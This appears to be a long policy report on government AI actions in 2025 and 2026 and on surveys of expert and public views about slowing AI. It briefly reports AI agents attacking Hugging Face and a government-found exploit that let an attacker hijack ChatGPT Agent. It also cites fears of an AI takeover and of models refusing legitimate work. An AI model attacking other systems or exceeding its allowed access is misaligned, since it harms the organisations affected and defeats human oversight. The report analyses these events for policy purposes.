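Companies made their own decisions to pause in 2026, but government actions in 2025 and 2026 are the best available evidence of how states behave once they are involved in AI. Some of these actions made AI companies answer to outsiders, while others removed rules or tried to speed up development. One government punished a company for refusing to drop its own safeguards. We can usually establish what a government did, but it is much harder to tell whether its actions changed the risk of a catastrophe.

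### Testing and disclosure

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the government, sometimes before their release. It relies on developers for access and can't block a model. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to repairs. The institute's American counterpart found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick that misled the agent could take control about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one working day.

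These repairs were small, but few government actions on AI have a better documented effect on safety. Private testers find such flaws too, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI in 2026, so the governments improved safety only by finding flaws that private testers would have missed.

The European Union, California and New York have gone further and passed binding rules for the developers of the most capable models.

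| | What developers must do | What happens if they don't | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the strongest general-purpose models | Assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft | The European Commission can demand documents, test a model, order its withdrawal, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
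| California | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
| New York | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | From January 2027 |

Only the European rules let officials take a model off the market, and their fines are much larger. A company with $50 billion in revenue could owe $1.5 billion in Europe, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

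California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Legislators designed it to inform officials about accidents rather than to approve models in advance, so the attack doesn't mean the law failed, but it shows that a disclosure rule does little to contain an AI system. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, so it is too early to tell whether they have changed how companies build models. Illinois had laws on biometric data and on AI in employment by May 2026, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Those laws mainly protect people from intrusive or unfair uses of AI, not from catastrophes.

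### Rules that governments delayed or attacked

In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers report safety tests of their largest models. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement.

Some Republicans in Congress then tried to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that this would encourage innovation and help the United States keep pace with China. They later shortened the ban to five years and limited it to states seeking federal broadband grants, but the Senate still rejected it 99 to 1 (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium on AI Laws*).

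Trump tried again by executive order in December 2025. He told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge them. The task force began work in January, but Commerce's review and several other steps had stalled by May, as National Law Review reported. The Justice Department also joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

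This campaign has had little documented effect on frontier safety rules. The California and New York laws survived, and Connecticut passed a new AI bill five months after Trump's order. The threat of a lawsuit may have discouraged other states, but that is an inference. Companies reasonably complain that many different state rules could be expensive to follow without making anyone safer. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) quotes Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warning that such a "patchwork" could disrupt innovation at a critical time. The complaint would be stronger if Congress had a federal safety standard ready to replace the state laws.

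The European Union also postponed most of the strict duties it had planned for developers and users of "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants. These duties were due to start in August 2026. The EU delayed them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, partly because the technical standards companies need to comply weren't ready. The delay leaves people with less protection against faulty decisions, but it probably changes the risk of catastrophe very little, because the EU kept its separate rules for the strongest general-purpose models.

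### Permits and chips

Arnold & Porter's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) describes three executive orders that Trump signed alongside the plan in July 2025, including one to speed up permits for data centres and one to promote exports of American AI. CIO Dive reported that Trump said the United States would do "whatever it takes" to lead the world in AI.

The administration clearly wanted to speed up AI, but it is unclear how far it succeeded. Companies had strong commercial reasons to build data centres anyway, and a faster permit doesn't help a company that is waiting for chips or electricity. Measuring the order's effect would require estimating how many data centres would have opened later without it.

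The administration's decisions on chip exports are harder to classify. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Officials who favour such sales argue that the trade keeps China dependent on American technology. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. That is more than eight times Fithian's minimum estimate of the number OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra, although the approved chips are older and weaker. If they had all arrived, they could have shrunk the American lead that the administration gives as its reason for not slowing down.

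None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said that it had halted H200 shipments to China. So the approvals show what the government was willing to risk, but not that they sped up Chinese AI. In November, however, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on rented computing power and restricted exports to Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

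The Megaspeed case also raises the question of whose interests the officials were serving. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. These events are consistent with regulatory capture but don't prove it.

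### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The American government's clash with Anthropic began over contract terms. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms had always prohibited them from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had accepted these terms and given Anthropic a top-secret security clearance.

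In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop them. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without them. Biden had used the same act to make developers report safety tests.

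Anthropic's chief executive gave his reasons two days later in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the government can legally buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He thought the law had not caught up with this. He also considered today's models too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human, though he did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. He added that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

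The department argued that elected leaders, not technology executives, should decide how the armed forces fight. Its spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to DW. In a memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also claimed that Anthropic had wanted a role in approving operations. He later explained that, in one meeting, the company had offered to consider exceptions to its limits if officials called when the need arose.

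On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The formal designation followed in early March under two laws. On the day Anthropic received notice, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote that they were "very close". By April, the government was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos.

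Two courts then ruled differently. In August Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She found that the company could not see, change or switch off a model once the military had installed it, and that the military tested each new model before using it. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, 2–1. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse legitimate military work. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals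 court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The judges partly addressed different questions. Lin relied on Anthropic's inability to interfere with a model already in use. The majority in Washington found it sufficient that Anthropic trains the models and could in theory build new restrictions into a later version, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the government opposes. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

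The case matters for safety because both of Anthropic's limits would make it harder for a ruler to seize or keep power with AI. But there is no public evidence that the department planned to use Claude in either of the ways the limits prohibited. The documented effects are that the military began removing Claude and barred its contractors from using it for department work. Lin also found that the punishment had discouraged others from speaking out. Any effect on the risk of dictatorship or weapons accidents is an inference.

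The department had a serious argument, since an army needs to know that its equipment will work, and people who worry about AI companies' power have reason to object when one sets limits for an elected government. But the department could have solved that problem by buying from another company. Amodei had offered to help it change suppliers, and Lin agreed that it was free to do so. The punishment went well beyond changing suppliers, and it is hard to explain as a security measure when officials were still trying to sign a contract with the same company.

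### Voluntary reviews and the White House Accord

Mythos also changed the administration's approach to testing. In May, after previews of the model raised fears about cyberattacks, officials considered requiring companies to get government clearance before releasing some frontier models. Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to Trump, compared the idea to drug approval. Trump backed away from an expected order that month because of concerns about regulation, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

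The order he signed on June 2 was much weaker. It lets developers volunteer their models for government review up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners (A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, using secret tests of their cyber abilities. The order also rules out a mandatory licence, according to National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). Axios reported that Amodei called for compulsory tests covering more dangers.

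The order probably lets officials learn about dangerous cyber abilities sooner, which could help them protect government systems. A developer can still decline a review, or release the model regardless of what the reviewers find. There is no public record of a review under the order delaying or changing a model, although any such record might well be secret.

On September 29 Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They promised four layers of protection:

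- controls on their models during training and use, including measures to stop them hacking other systems
- an internal team to check those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the rest

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. It names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out, so one company could hire a much less demanding auditor than another. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei was more positive and thought it encouraged steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed. The companies had until the end of the year to hire their auditors, so in December there was little to judge.

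Only days before the signing, Trump had refused to slow AI development. His position is consistent if he wants to know what AI systems can do but doesn't want that knowledge to slow American companies down. The emphasis of the government's testing body has changed in a similar way. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and after being renamed twice it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name doesn't prove that its tests are worse. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that Congress will ask how changes in its leadership and staff have affected its capacity and independence.

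### The outlook for federal law in 2027

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but with 56 senators they will need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto will be harder still. But Lau and colleagues reported on December 1 that Democrats had won at least 259 House seats, so an override would need at most 31 Republican votes there rather than 40.

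Congress is therefore more likely to investigate in early 2027 than to pass a major safety law. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to them within 48 hours of detection, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. The request isn't legally binding, but from January the same leaders can issue subpoenas. They can also question officials about the Pentagon dispute and the export approvals. If investigators published the results of government model reviews, they would supply some of the missing evidence.

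Several bills are ready or nearly ready. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which she wrote with Republican Jay Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, expand incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes, and the bill can't pass the Senate without Republican votes. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to lead the committee responsible for AI, wants enforceable safety standards and independent audits before release. Democrats disagree about whether to license AI companies, make them liable for harm, or give them federal charters like the ones banks have.

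Restrictions on chip exports have better prospects. The Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both support adding some to the annual defence bill, possibly before the new Congress meets. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. The ban would protect the American lead, which gives American companies time to slow down, but it wouldn't require them to do so.

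Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026) points out that Trump's order against state AI laws and his June order on voluntary reviews both remain in force after the election. Congress can refuse to fund some of the work under these orders, but it can't easily replace it with something stricter.

Voters may also push Congress to act on AI for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% of respondents in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Candidates had campaigned on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Limits on data centres could slow AI down, but politicians who adopt them to lower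 electricity bills have no particular reason to time the delay for the most dangerous stage, or to make sure anyone uses it for safety research.

### How each side can read this record

Opponents of government involvement can point out that the federal government made its safety measures voluntary, so a company could decline a review of a dangerous model without penalty. But when one company refused to remove two limits on military use, the president threatened it with "major civil and criminal consequences". Export policy changed direction within a year, and a new president cancelled Biden's reporting rule in a day. Anyone who wants to give the federal government the power to block models has to expect that officials like these will sometimes hold it.

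Supporters can answer that the government did all this without any AI safety law. Hegseth used procurement laws that Congress had passed in 2010 and 2018 for other purposes, and a president who leaves AI companies unregulated still commands the army and its budget. Where legislators wrote specific safety duties, as in California and Europe, the rules survived federal hostility or pressure for delay. Government testers in Britain and the United States found flaws that companies then fixed. Supporters can therefore argue that the way to prevent arbitrary use of power is to define in law what officials may demand and on what grounds.

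The supporters' answer is convincing about existing powers but weaker about new ones, because a licence that officials could refuse would have given Hegseth another threat. Courts might have stopped him eventually, but Lin's ruling came six months after the punishment began. A frontier company that had to wait six months for a licence could lose its whole lead, so it might give in even if it expected to win in court. A licensing law would be safer with short deadlines for officials, fast court appeals, and a ban on considering a company's politics or other government contracts.

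The record provides much less evidence about whether government involvement has lowered or raised the overall risk of catastrophe. It covers two years and only a few governments, and most of the documented effects are repaired flaws, cancelled contracts or approvals for chips that had not shipped. It does show that a government's aims can change with new evidence as well as with new leaders. The Trump administration came to office opposed to AI regulation, but after one alarming model it spent part of May considering compulsory approval. A worse incident might move the administration further toward regulation, though the Pentagon dispute suggests it could also respond by demanding more control for itself.

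## What experts say when asked about direction

AI researchers split almost evenly over whether AI should develop faster or slower. The best evidence comes from a survey led by Katja Grace, who wrote the 2022 essay on slowing down. She has led it four times since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the October 2023 survey, which questioned 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals.

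Some of these researchers were asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future", assuming that any change in speed affected all projects equally, and 675 answered. Grace's group repeated the question in December 2024 but didn't publish the answers until September 2026. The later figures in this table come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

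| Preferred pace | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% | 9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% | About 25% |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 29% |
| Faster | 38.4% | 34% |

In 2023, 38.4% of respondents wanted faster progress (22.8% "somewhat faster" and 15.6% "much faster"). That was less than four points above the share who wanted slower progress, a gap that could easily be chance in a sample of 675. The 2024 figures add up to only 97%, so small changes between the two years mean little. The clearest change is that support for much slower progress nearly doubled, though it stayed below 10%.

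Respondents had to assume that all projects would change speed equally, which removes the most common objection to slowing down, that rivals such as China would take the lead. At least a third still preferred faster progress, so fear of rivals can't be the whole reason for the disagreement. The same assumption means that an answer of "slower" doesn't show support for any real policy, because no real policy would slow every project equally.

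The question covers humanity's future in general, not only safety, so someone who thinks faster AI is more dangerous might still choose it for the sake of new medicines. This may help explain why the share who wanted slower progress remained about a third between the two surveys, even though the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, rose from 5% to 10%.

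Other wordings produce different results. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 40% of AI researchers in one survey said developers shouldn't build AI as quickly as possible, while 29% said they should. But a researcher who likes the present speed would probably also reject "as quickly as possible", so the 40% can't all count as supporters of a slowdown.

In early October 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported that almost 40% wanted the most advanced systems to develop more slowly. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), apparently describing the same survey, reported that more than half wanted to slow or stop frontier development. That share is well above the third who wanted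 slower progress in 2024, and the events of the summer may have changed some minds. But Cybernews asked about frontier systems, not AI in general, and a sample of 103 has a margin of error of about ten points. Nearly half of the respondents still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

### Agreement on particular safeguards

Experts agree much more about what a careful AI company should do. In 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, sent 92 experts a list of 50 practices for companies trying to build AGI, and 51 of them replied. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues found in *New Survey* that an average of 85.2% agreed with each practice. The table shows where some of the practices ranked among the 50 by average agreement.

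| Rank out of 50 | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| 2 | Test its models for dangerous capabilities |
| 3 | Have outsiders audit a powerful model before deployment |
| 10 | Report accidents and near misses to the government and other developers |
| 16 | Pause development if it detects sufficiently dangerous capabilities |
| 41 | Increase the computing power of its largest training runs only gradually |
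| 43 | Register large training runs with the government |
| 46 | Notify the government before deploying a powerful model |
| 49 | Avoid deploying models much more capable than any existing ones |

The same people rated all 50 practices on the same scale, so this is better evidence than a comparison between separate surveys. Practices that limit the pace of progress, or that involve the government before anything goes wrong, mostly ranked near the bottom, but even these had more supporters than opponents. The rule against large jumps in capability met the most disagreement, at only 16.2%.

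Reporting accidents to the government and pausing when a model proves dangerous both ranked fairly high. Companies take both steps in response to a particular event, whereas gradual scaling and advance registration apply even if nothing has gone wrong. The experts may have objected less to pauses or government involvement than to measures that apply without a specific sign of danger.

Some of the agreement probably comes from vague wording. Almost anyone can support a pause when capabilities are "sufficiently dangerous", because each reader decides what is sufficient.

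The 50 statements also describe what companies should do, so they don't show how many experts would want laws requiring these practices. GovAI selected the experts itself, and of the 33 who allowed it to publish their names, 11 worked at Google DeepMind. Respondents from companies like DeepMind agreed with the practices more than academics did, so a panel with more academics might have shown less agreement.

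There is less evidence about how much control experts want governments to have. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They assigned the most responsibility for dealing with these risks to AI developers and to governance bodies, including governments and regulators. But people can hold a government responsible without expecting it to do the job well. When the Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 foreign policy experts, only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI by 2035.

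### What the public wants

American voters strongly prefer some regulation to none. In June 2026, 78% chose mandatory safety and security standards for the most advanced AI, and 14% chose no regulation, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes an autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults, in which three-quarters wanted strong rules like those for medicines rather than industry self-regulation. Both organisations campaign for stricter AI policy, and "no regulation" is a weak alternative, but a 64-point gap is too large to be explained by the choice of question alone.

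Opinion is much more evenly divided on a pause. In September 2026, Public First polled more than 2,000 people for Politico in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* reports that 45% to 51%, depending on the country, thought AI was already advanced enough and that further development should pause, while 31% to 40% wanted work on more powerful systems to continue. People who voted for Trump in 2024 split 44% to 40% in favor of a pause.

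Like the experts, the public therefore agrees more about safety standards than about pace. The public also seems more eager than AI researchers to slow down, but this comparison is unreliable. Politico's poll asked people to choose between pausing and continuing, so someone who wanted somewhat slower progress had no suitable answer.

### How far to trust the answers

Most of the people invited to these surveys didn't reply. Grace's group sent its 2024 survey to 19,874 email addresses, and about 10% of the recipients answered. In that survey, 34% chose slower progress. If researchers who wanted slower progress were one and a half times as likely to answer as everyone else, the true share among all those invited would be only about 26%. If they were less likely to answer by the same factor, it would be about 44%. Most groups of researchers replied to the 2023 survey at similar rates, which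 is reassuring, but within each group, those who didn't reply could still hold different views from those who did.

Researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented as well, because their employers now publish less at the conferences the survey samples from. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter shows what some of them think. It had more than 1,200 signatures a day after publication, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. But only supporters sign a petition, so the letter can't show what most employees think.

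Small changes in wording can also have large effects on the answers. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, which sounds almost the same, the date was 2098. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked.

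Surveys give a different picture when they ask researchers what worries them instead of how likely a disaster is. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which more than 4,000 AI researchers answered "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. Yet about half of the researchers in Grace's 2024 survey put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more. Both results could be accurate, since a person can take a 10% risk seriously and still worry more about the fake videos they see every day.

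Most of these answers are also out of date. GovAI's experts and both groups of Grace's respondents answered before the Hugging Face attack. The researchers in the Cybernews survey answered after it, but before METR reported in November that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how the warnings became much more urgent after that report and some sceptics partly changed their minds. A survey of researchers in December might therefore find more support for slowing down.

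Even a perfect survey would show only what AI researchers believe. Whether a slowdown makes AI safer depends partly on politics, company behaviour and foreign policy, which researchers have no special training to predict. Their even split is good evidence that the question is hard, but it doesn't mean both answers are equally likely to be right.

### Why informed people remain unsure

People who have studied AI policy for years disagree too. In 2021, Luke Muehlhauser ran AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing "intermediate goals" with other veterans of the field. These are narrower than preventing a catastrophe but broader than a single project. In global health, developing a cheaper malaria vaccine would be an example.

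Muehlhauser found very little consensus on which goals would do more good than harm, or even on whether faster or slower AI progress would lower existential risk from AI. He thought there might be less consensus than a few years earlier, perhaps because the field had more veterans, who brought more views. His team struggled to find good grants to make and mostly funded research, training, and the few goals it had come to think were worth pursuing.

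He also warned that several people, including him, had tried to resolve these questions without much success. A reader replied that hardly anyone had seriously tried, and reported seeing few lists of possible goals or exercises to plan for different futures. If so, some of the uncertainty came from a lack of effort rather than from the difficulty of the questions.

Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* asked respondents how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals, and what overall plan they would propose for managing advanced AI. In October and November 2022, the think tank wrote to 229 people it considered knowledgeable, and 107 replied. Rethink Priorities has a policy on how readers may share the findings, so they are not summarized here.

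These goals are hard to judge partly because most of them depend on a long chain of effects. Suppose a charity trains AI experts to work in government. The experts join agencies, officials pay more attention to AI, the government passes new rules, the rules slow companies down, and safety researchers use the extra time. Any of these five steps could have the opposite of the intended effect. For example, officials who pay more attention to AI might decide to race to develop it.

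Two reversals cancel out, so the programme helps only if an even number of steps reverse the effect. If each of *n* steps has an independent chance *q* of reversing the effect, the chance that the programme helps is (1 + (1 − 2*q*)^*n*)/2. When *q* is 10%, that is 90% for one step, 66% for five and 55% for ten. Someone can therefore be fairly confident about each step and still be almost completely unsure whether the programme helps.

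People can only slowly learn from experience whether such guesses are right, because there is no control group. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a new law cut the yearly risk of catastrophe from 2% to 1%, and a 50% chance that it had no effect. Ten years then pass without a catastrophe. The chance of that was 90% if the law worked and 82% if it didn't, so your confidence that it worked should rise only from 50% to about 53%. People could learn faster from smaller accidents, which happen more often, but only if those accidents have the same causes as catastrophes.

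Many policies also reduce one risk while increasing another. Merging AI companies, for example, could reduce competition but centralise power. Experts in the 2025 study put both risks among the five most severe sources of harm over the next five years, so people who fear both could still disagree about mergers.

The Great American AI Act presents the same difficulty. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft in June 2026, and Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called it the most serious AI safety bill so far. It would require frontier developers to hire licensed auditors to judge whether they were doing enough about catastrophic risks. But it would also override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Anton Leicht argued that the bill would begin to build the federal institutions needed to govern AI, and that waiting for a better one would waste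 valuable time. Others didn't want to prevent states from strengthening their safety laws when Congress had not yet passed any. Which side is right depends heavily on what later Congresses would do, which nobody can learn from the bill's text.

Whether a policy makes AI safer or less safe can also depend on who acts and when. Muehlhauser expected many of the most important decisions to come during an "AI crunch time", probably lasting between two and 15 years. He thought officials in a few countries, including the United States and China, and the companies with the most computing power would make many of them. A funder who supported a new government power in 2021 had to guess who would control it during those years.

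People who once saw value in AI progress can come to favor a pause as dangerous AI gets closer. Paul Christiano earlier defended making models more useful because holding them back could lead to more abrupt change. In November 2026, according to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, he predicted that AI systems might take over within six to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. The two positions are compatible if a pause is more valuable late in AI development than early.

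### Disagreements that evidence could settle

Some of the disagreement is about things people will eventually observe. In spring 2026, forecasters estimated when an AI model would achieve an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median estimate was 2028 among "superforecasters" (generalists with strong forecasting records), 2030 among experts, and 2037 among members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. METR's tests should show which group was closest.

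Evidence could also narrow the dispute about AI speeding up its own development. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a small study that asked forecasters how likely AI was to soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave this a 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% if AI systems were assumed to outperform human researchers on month-long projects. So some of the doubt was about whether AI would become that capable, which researchers can check by testing later models.

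The evidence may exist but not be public. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic before publishing their November report, but Anthropic removed the most important data because it could have helped competitors. Mother Jones reported that one sceptic complained the report was "missing too much", and that METR's Ajeya Cotra agreed the debate urgently needed far more concrete evidence. Independent researchers might resolve some of this disagreement without waiting for new models if they could examine the data.

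*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But they disagreed about how to govern it, and some explained why certain remedies might be worse than the problem.

For other questions, the evidence may come too late. Whether people can control a superintelligence is a factual question, but the most direct test would be to build one. Experiments on weaker models help only as far as those models resemble a superintelligence. Nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy that a country rejected, so people will still disagree about some past decisions even after they know the results.

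Evidence also can't settle how much to value future people, or how much risk a country should take to stay ahead. In a survey of American security professionals by the Institute for Security and Technology, a majority put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership (*Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 2026; see also Mauro, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Yet almost half of the Trump voters in Politico's poll thought the United States should not fall behind other countries, even if that meant taking risks. The two groups could agree on the chance of a catastrophe and still want opposite policies.
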